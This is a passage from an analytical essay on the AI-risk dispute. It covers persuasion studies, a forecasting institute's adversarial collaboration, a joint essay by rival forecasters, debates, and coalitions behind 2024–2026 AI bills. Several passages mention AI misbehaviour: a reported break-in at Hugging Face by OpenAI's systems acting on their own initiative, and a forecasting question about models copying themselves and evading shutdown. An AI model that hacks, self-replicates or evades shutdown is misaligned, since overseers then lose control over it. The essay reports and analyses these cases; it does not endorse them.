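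These studies give safety advocates little reason to expect that a better-written article will win over sceptical researchers. People who have already heard the arguments, or who know enough to think of their own objections, may need a longer exchange in which somebody answers those objections. The talk at Harvard allowed about a quarter of an hour for questions from the whole audience.

### Feelings towards the other camp

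The table compares the main studies on the four outcomes that matter in the dispute between safety advocates and their critics. These experiments can't show which laws eventually result, so the last column gives support for policy or willingness to act.

| Study | Belief about AI | Feelings towards the other camp | Cooperation with it | Policy support or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | More concern about catastrophe, no consistent fall in concern about present harms | Not measured | Not measured | Not part of the article's analysis |
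| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Jobs and children ranked as most likely to prompt action |
| Battiston and colleagues | More mentions of job losses after the pessimistic statement | Not measured | Not measured | Demand for intervention up 6.7 points after it, with no effect left two months later |
| Roniger | Perceived risk highest after the frightening article | Not measured | Not measured | More support for regulation after all three articles |
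| Existential Risk Observatory | Estimated chance of extinction up 6.8 points | Not measured | Not measured | No rise in support for military involvement in AI |
| Hou and colleagues (Doomsday packet) | Worse opinion of AI's effect on society | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated risk up about 6 points | Not measured | Not measured | Agreement that the risk is a global priority up from 93 to 96 per cent |
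| Field | Little change | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Engagious | Catastrophe more plausible after a real incident | Not measured | Not measured | Support for six measures regardless of worry |

No study measured whether a message changed readers' opinions of safety advocates, ethics critics or accelerationists, or made readers more willing to work with any of them. The closest questions were one about feelings towards AI in Hoes and Gilardi's second study and some from Battiston and colleagues about trust in governments, parties, unions and technology tycoons.

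No experiment therefore shows that one way of describing AI risk reduces hostility between the camps or that another increases it. The results on belief cannot stand in for results on hostility, because in the comparison of 25 treatments for hostility between American parties, a treatment's effect on dislike was a poor guide to its effect on other outcomes. Most participants in the AI-risk experiments were also members of the public, who belong to none of the camps, and Field did not ask experts about ethics critics.

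The advice to lead with present harms could damage relations with ethics critics. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children partly to build support for measures against larger risks. Ethics critics may conclude from this that safety advocates are using other people's causes for their own ends, as some already suspect. But a safety group that helped to pass a law on wage theft by management software might earn some trust, whatever its motives.

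Researchers could test both possibilities cheaply. They could show each participating ethics researcher one of three statements from a safety organisation: one that warns only of extinction, one that adds a sentence about present harms, or one that reports money and staff committed to reducing those harms. They could then ask how warmly participants felt towards the organisation and offer them a real invitation to review a paper or plan an evaluation with one of its researchers. Counting how many accepted, and how many were still working together six months later, would begin to fill the two empty columns.

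## What happens when advocates and sceptics work through their disagreement together

An article or a public talk gives sceptical experts little chance to object and hear an answer. Some safety advocates and sceptics have tried a slower method, in which they agree on a question and spend days or weeks on it together. The fullest record comes from an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which the two sides agree on how to find out why they disagree or who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran it in April and May 2023.

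### The tournament and its sequel

From June to October 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chances of various disasters and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance.

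Readers of the results suspected that the participants had not engaged properly with the arguments. Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular with safety advocates, thought many of them had never met the arguments before and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. Other readers complained that few of the experts could make the case for AI risk well. If these readers were right, better-chosen participants with more time should have moved closer to agreement.

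*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and given good reasons. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly safety researchers, whom it expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, recommended or approved them.

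For eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum. Every fortnight each participant also had a video call with somebody from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when a discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

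### What changed in eight weeks

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The gap shrank by about a fifth, but the discussions account for little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like a response to an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had corrected a typing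 error.

The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025 as an exploration of "the limits of adversarial collaboration", according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have similar limits. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. Some of them could at least run joint studies that showed when each side's theory held, but nobody can yet run such studies about the year 2100.

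The groups did learn to describe each other's views. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, both groups cited the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, both cited fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and companies' incentives to be careless.

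The match was not perfect, and the institute judged it without independent raters. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out, the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The concerned participants' list left out the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous. Still, the project makes Alexander's explanation look much weaker, because people who had spent 80 hours on the subject and could state most of the opposing case remained unconvinced.

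The institute also asked how participants felt about the other group. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. The institute did not ask this question at the start, so it is unclear whether the project improved these feelings. But after two months of argument, most participants were satisfied with the other group even though the two groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 100.

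### How to score a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, almost all of which would have an answer by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took people about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. It gave each question two scores. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates.

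One of the best questions for narrowing the gap concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. The table shows the answers of one typical pair, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael.

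| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators find the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will widen to 30.3 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If evaluators don't find them, Yael will relax a little and the gap will shrink to 19.2 points. The institute combined the pair's estimates of the chance that evaluators will find the abilities, 15 and 31.5 per cent, into a single figure of about 22 per cent. The expected gap is (0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2), or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than the present gap, a reduction of just under 5 per cent. The institute's official score, which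 uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement, is 5.35 per cent.

Even this small reduction depends on using the combined figure of 22 per cent for the chance that these abilities will appear by 2030, which is lower than Yael's 31.5. With Yael's own figure, the average risk after the answer is known is (0.315 × 30.5) + (0.685 × 19.4), or 22.9 per cent, the same as before. This is true of any consistent forecaster, since somebody who expected to be less worried on average after hearing the answer ought to be less worried already. In effect, the score measures how much closer the two would come if Yael had somewhat overestimated the chance that these abilities will appear by 2030.

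### Why no question did much better

The sceptics' estimates were too low for them to expect much change. A person who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 1 per cent, because a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. The answers would also arrive 70 years before 2100. And participants considered only one question at a time, so nobody knows how they would respond to several surprises together, which may be how people usually change their minds about something this large.

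The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 per cent. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference to them, and learning the answer would be expected to widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10 per cent. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5 per cent or more.

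Each group would therefore learn most from seeing people who reason as it does change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of convincing new evidence than simply conform. A safety advocate who wants to persuade forecasters might then do better by convincing one respected superforecaster than by publishing another statement from alignment researchers.

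Participants would interpret some evidence in opposite ways. The institute asked how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their estimates. Some took such growth as a sign that very powerful AI had arrived, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

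These answers may be poor predictions of what participants would really do. When the concerned group spent ten minutes estimating the risk if two AI disasters happened, the second deadlier or costlier than the first, its median estimate was 37 per cent. When it spent an hour on nearly the same question, its median estimate was 17 per cent. Concerned participants also often said particular policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of growing attention from policymakers and the public. If people cannot predict what will change their minds, a ranking of cruxes based on their predictions will contain the same errors.

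### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it ever would. Both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90 per cent and the median concerned participant at 88 per cent. The institute then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in average well-being. The figures below are medians, so they may not add up.

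| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three sceptics thought it would never happen.

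This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the list mixes extinction with much milder disasters, and most evidence on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. The groups still disagreed widely about the risk this century. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100 was 1 per cent, and the advocates' was 32 per cent.

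Several sceptics nevertheless found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance. Safety advocates may not need to persuade such people that the risk is higher before asking them to support a policy.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to treat survival as the default and consider what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Somebody has to build a superhuman system, it has to acquire hostile or indifferent goals, people have to lose control of it, and it has to succeed in killing everyone. If each step has an even chance, the risk is about 6 per cent. Concerned participants tended to treat extinction as the default and count the things that must go right. If there are four of those, each with an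 even chance, the chance of survival is about 6 per cent and the risk of extinction is about 94 per cent. Both calculations are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not settle the dispute.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about the lesson. One suggested that safety advocates rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history, which can have no direct precedent. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the advocates' failure to persuade capable forecasters was strong evidence against their argument. That evidence would be stronger if superforecasters had a good record on AI.

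### What AI progress has settled since

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that then occurred. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and reached a similar verdict. It found that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated the pace of progress.

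Progress has also settled one of the 2023 cruxes, which was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of a set of famous mathematical problems. The set included the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026. The median sceptic had given such a result a 20 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 10 per cent. But neither group expected it to matter much. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant would put it at 20 per cent. By their own account, then, the proof should have done little to bring them together.

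The better cruxes concern what AI systems do when they escape human control. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems comes close to meeting two of them. One is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive system after it seeks power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The break-in meets the hacking condition, but the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system. The other, the METR question, requires evaluators to find all three abilities, and one successful attack doesn't establish that a model can copy itself or evade shutdown. If evaluators did find all three, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from about 0.1 to 1 per cent, still far below the concerned group's.

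The sceptics' underestimation of the speed of AI progress counts against their view that AI able to overpower humanity is centuries away, but it has less bearing on their beliefs that killing everybody is difficult and that governments would react to early disasters. A superforecaster could therefore admit to having been badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still put the risk by 2100 at around 1 per cent.

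### The essay that rivals wrote together

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop on the future of AI. Thomas Larsen, one of the team behind *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, both attended. They and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for predictions about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

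Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides had in common. Larsen, Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan rewrote it with him until all of them could accept it. Asterisk published the resulting essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do by computer, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the 11 points and the disagreements recorded in the essay.

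| What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | The *AI 2027* team thinks this might stop being true somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether anybody could build it in a laboratory, without long feedback from the real world |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much benchmark scores say about real jobs |
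| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Whether the failures will last five to ten years or much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI without it |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Whether people could hand over such control later, after rigorous proof of safety |
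| 8. Transparency, audits and incident reporting are useful | None recorded |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | None recorded |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None recorded |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether self-improving AI would produce an explosion at all |

Points 8 and 9 are the least surprising, because both sides had reasons to want more information whichever of them was right. Narayanan and Kapoor made a larger concession in point 6, agreeing that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. In point 10, the *AI 2027* team conceded that deploying AI widely brings immediate benefits and can help defenders against attacks, which readers of their scenario might not expect.

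The two sides disagreed about the long term as much as before. Lifland, Larsen and Kokotajlo gave median dates for strong AGI of 2035, 2033 and 2030 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also accepted that their framework would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

Events in 2026 have already contradicted one prediction that both sides shared, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its unreleased models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. Their statement that AI before strong AGI could not work alone for long periods also looks doubtful, since agents now often finish software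 tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Other predictions have been more accurate. Models have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, as predicted in point 3, and people still do most jobs.

Opponents can therefore agree on something wrong, even when each side has an incentive to catch the other's mistakes. The error counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor than against the *AI 2027* team, which had accepted the forecast for early 2029 "only barely" because its members thought much faster progress was plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that discovery is different from adoption.

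The agreement on policy has lasted longer. Kapoor and Narayanan still backed the measures in point 8 in 2026, and in September that year Narayanan was interested in regulating self-improving AI, which goes a step beyond point 11. The six also said in the essay that they were working together on ways to tell early which of the two futures was arriving. If they succeed, they will have a set of near-term questions that separates the two views, something the institute's participants could not produce.

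### RAND's proposal to start from shared goals

The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American policy research organisation, seeks what RAND's *Framing the Challenge* calls "analytic common ground" beyond disputes about definitions. In March 2026, Predd, Baker and colleagues proposed in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* two things that humanity needs to benefit from AI, however fast the technology develops. People must keep meaningful control over their lives while living alongside AI systems, and rival powers must keep the world stable enough for anyone to build the institutions this requires.

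In a summary for Chinese readers, also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) was most struck by the application to the United States and China. Both governments want to avoid losing the ability to make their own decisions, and rivals can share that interest without trusting each other.

Predd and colleagues want strategists to turn polarised debates into work on concrete plans. They start by asking how to preserve human control, which has an advantage over the institute's starting point because people can discuss it without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. But few people in any camp oppose human control, and they may still disagree about how to preserve it. An accelerationist may want America to build the most powerful AI first, while a safety advocate may want everyone to slow down. They could test each plan against their shared goal, but they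 would still need the kind of detailed work that went into the joint essay to find out where their plans conflict.

### Debates in front of an audience

Most people who follow the AI dispute have seen the two sides debate. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. The side that gains votes wins, so the sceptics won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

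A shift of a few points in one self-selected audience is weak evidence of which arguments are stronger. At the Harvard talk in 2026, with a different speaker and format, the audience's estimate of the risk moved the other way. Neither vote measured whether the people on stage understood each other better or would work together again.

Debates also create different incentives from joint projects. A debater may lose votes by conceding a good point, whereas the joint essay could include only what both sides would sign. A debater can win by caricaturing an opponent's view if the audience doesn't notice. In the institute's calls, participants had to summarise an opponent's view to that opponent, who could correct them on the spot.

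Debates reach far more people than adversarial collaborations do. A collaboration that occupies 22 people for eight weeks will not inform the public directly, and a written list of agreements is less entertaining than a debate. Opponents could combine the two methods by publishing a joint statement first and then debating only the points on which they still disagree.

### Who agrees to take part

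The institute chose participants partly because they were collaborative, and paid them by the hour. Carlini's co-authors had already been talking to one another at conferences. Both groups' good relations may therefore reflect who took part more than the method. A safety advocate who invited a hostile critic to a similar project could not count on the same result.

The institute's participants were patient, well paid and cooperative, yet their beliefs barely converged, so a less willing group seems unlikely to converge more in the same time. But the sceptics had spent months in the 2022 tournament and ended it with estimates below 1 per cent, so recruitment excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. People meeting the arguments for the first time might change their minds more.

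The arrangements were also slightly uneven. The institute asked the sceptics to read essays by Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the project's funder, and arranged sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent sceptical reading. Panels of the funder's researchers would also have settled disputes about the central question.

Both projects brought safety advocates together with people who doubt their forecasts. Neither invited ethics critics or accelerationists as groups, and a forecasting exercise would suit many of them badly. Someone who objects to prioritising extinction risk will not be won over by being asked to spend 80 hours estimating its probability. Emily Bender, who denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent technology, would reject the wording of nearly every question.

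In an adversarial collaboration, ethics critics would need to help choose the questions. These might include whether a particular audit law has led companies to fix discriminatory hiring software, or whether money for safety research has come out of budgets for work on present harms. Either answer to each question would count against somebody's position, and researchers could investigate both within a few years.

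## Coalitions between people who disagree about AI risk

Members of a coalition only have to agree on what to ask for. A coalition can therefore include people who would never have joined the projects in which forecasters and essayists worked through their disagreements, because those participants first had to accept the same questions. Since 2024, safety advocates have campaigned alongside actors' unions, conservative broadcasters, bereaved parents and a few ethics critics.

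### Two California bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

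The sponsors of California's SB 1047 were the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic inequality. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill because they feared catastrophe. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Elon Musk also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

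OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Developers of open models feared that they would be liable for what other people did with their work.

Both houses passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions, an objection an ethics critic could also have made. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and training-data disclosure, so a year of argument about catastrophe had not stopped California from legislating on present harms.

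Newsom then asked Li and two other experts for a report on how to govern the most capable models, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on their recommendations. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. SB 53 omitted the earlier bill's liability clause, and Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits as it moved through the legislature. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

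The supporters therefore got a law passed on the second attempt by giving up most of what their opponents had objected to, including the compulsory audit, which safety advocates, ethics critics and normal-technology sceptics all say they want.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz and much of the technology industry argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and stay ahead of China.

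The clause threatened many unrelated state laws, so people with different concerns could oppose it without agreeing on which of those laws were good. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI copies of their voices. Republican governors were defending their states' powers, and child-safety groups were defending laws on chatbots. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, testified against the moratorium from the ethics side. Safety advocates wanted to save bills then before the California and New York legislatures, and Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt. Steve Bannon campaigned against the clause as a gift to technology companies.

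Blackburn accepted a compromise with Cruz, a five-year ban with exceptions for children's safety and artists' likenesses, then withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. That margin exaggerates the agreement, because once the compromise had collapsed, the clause's supporters had little reason to keep defending it, and Cruz also voted to remove it.

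The coalition had blocked one clause in one bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Whether a federal law should override state laws was still a main dispute between groups that spent on the 2026 elections, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

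### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement is one sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. A short preamble lists people's concerns and puts economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before the risk of extinction, so a signatory who doubted that AI would kill everyone could still find a reason to sign.

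The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. Signing this statement would have meant agreeing to give up a stated goal of their companies, whereas the 2023 sentence contained no demands on them. Gebru and Bender were not among the signatories the institute publicised either.

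The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban or who would decide when scientists agreed. No government adopted it, but the institute used almost the same sentence in its next document.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

About 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans in January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* summarises The Verge's report on the meeting. Participants did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, excluded AI companies because it thought corporate influence had dominated earlier conferences, such as its own at Asilomar in 2017. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* programme, was surprised by the range of people in the room but said they soon agreed on the main safety concerns.

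The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute published on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings. Some are long-standing demands of safety advocates, including off-switches, a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves, and a conditional prohibition of superintelligence. Others deal with monopolies, company liability, addictive chatbots, personal data, and AI that takes the place of family or faith. Under the declaration, executives could go to prison for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children. By late 2026 more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed.

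Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* named Bannon, Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the progressive group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and SAG-AFTRA among the supporters. The institute was spending $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive at Microsoft, is now one of the first names on the declaration's website, although nobody from the industry was supposed to shape the text.

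The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles but issued its own statement. It argued that people should not concede that AI adoption is inevitable and that workers should help decide when and how employers use it. It also asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, and safeguards against discrimination. None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination, copyright or the people who label data for AI companies. Those subjects are central to the ethics critics' work, and leaving them out may have made it easier for both Bannon and the teachers' union to agree on the text.

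### How ethics critics responded

Meredith Whittaker, a prominent ethics critic who had called existential risk a "ghost story", signed the declaration. Dawn lists her among the signatories as president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging service. She had plenty of reasons to sign that had nothing to do with extinction, such as the clauses on personal data, corporate power and legal responsibility, but the declaration she signed also includes the clause on superintelligence.

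Two days after the Washington assembly, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) attacked the alliance in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They complained of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" and said policymakers who should know better were falling for Big Tech's own story. They argue that people who fear AI and people who promote it both wrongly believe that powerful autonomous AI is inevitable. Their reading list for worried friends includes Gebru and Torres's work on the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and a Wired interview whose headline has Gebru saying that the talk of doom is "Meant to Distract Us".

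Gebru made a similar case after the midterms. Duran (2026) introduced a podcast conversation with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. The episode covers what language models are, the behaviour of technology executives, which Duran calls cult-like, and the environmental harm from data centres, which Gebru considers largely unnecessary. Gebru was attacking the story about superintelligence in general rather than the text of the declaration.

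The wider left is also divided. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes a dispute that sets Sanders and the whistleblowers against leftists who dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps to sell it. The article agrees with Sanders that the dangers are real and calls for organised labour and state regulation to confront them together. It objects to treating whistleblowers as tech bros or data-centre construction workers as class traitors.

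### The Washington assembly

The Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the day after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes nearly 300 people packed into a hotel ballroom for an all-day event. Attendees included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Scripps News listed speakers including the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the president of the American Federation of Teachers and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

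Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. They did not appear together, as The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* pointed out, and they offered no common proposal. Both accused a few very rich men, whom they called oligarchs, of making decisions that belong to the public. Sanders said that anyone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, and Bannon said the country needed time.

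Sanders and Bannon disagreed about how to get it. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until scientists had helped to write safety rules. He also wanted binding international standards. Bannon told the audience that he favoured executive action over legislation, and he wanted to put pressure on Trump to take it. According to Texas Public Radio, he also wanted a national regulatory body, which Congress would ordinarily have to create and fund.

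Neither Bannon's route nor Sanders's looked promising that week. Bannon's depended on a president who had just dismissed the danger, and Sanders's depended on a Republican-controlled Congress. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China win.

The two men had opposite plans for China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington the following week, and compared such a treaty to the arms agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon wanted what he called a quarantine, which would cut off China's access to advanced chips and American capital and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. He cited the containment of the Soviet Union as his precedent.

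Both plans address the objection that China will race ahead if America slows down. Under Sanders's plan China would slow down too, while under Bannon's it would lack the technology to catch up. But the American government could hardly pursue both at once. A treaty to pause AI needs inspectors and some technical contact between the two countries, and a quarantine would end that contact. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be.

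*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The resignations and the companies' own calls for a slowdown may have influenced her as much as anything said in the ballroom.

### Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed stopping the construction of data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The September bill, which Sanders wrote with Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, goes much further.

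In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. An individual who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

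The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold for an advanced system as 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's bills. Under the proposal, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already available, until the new department had its staff and rules.

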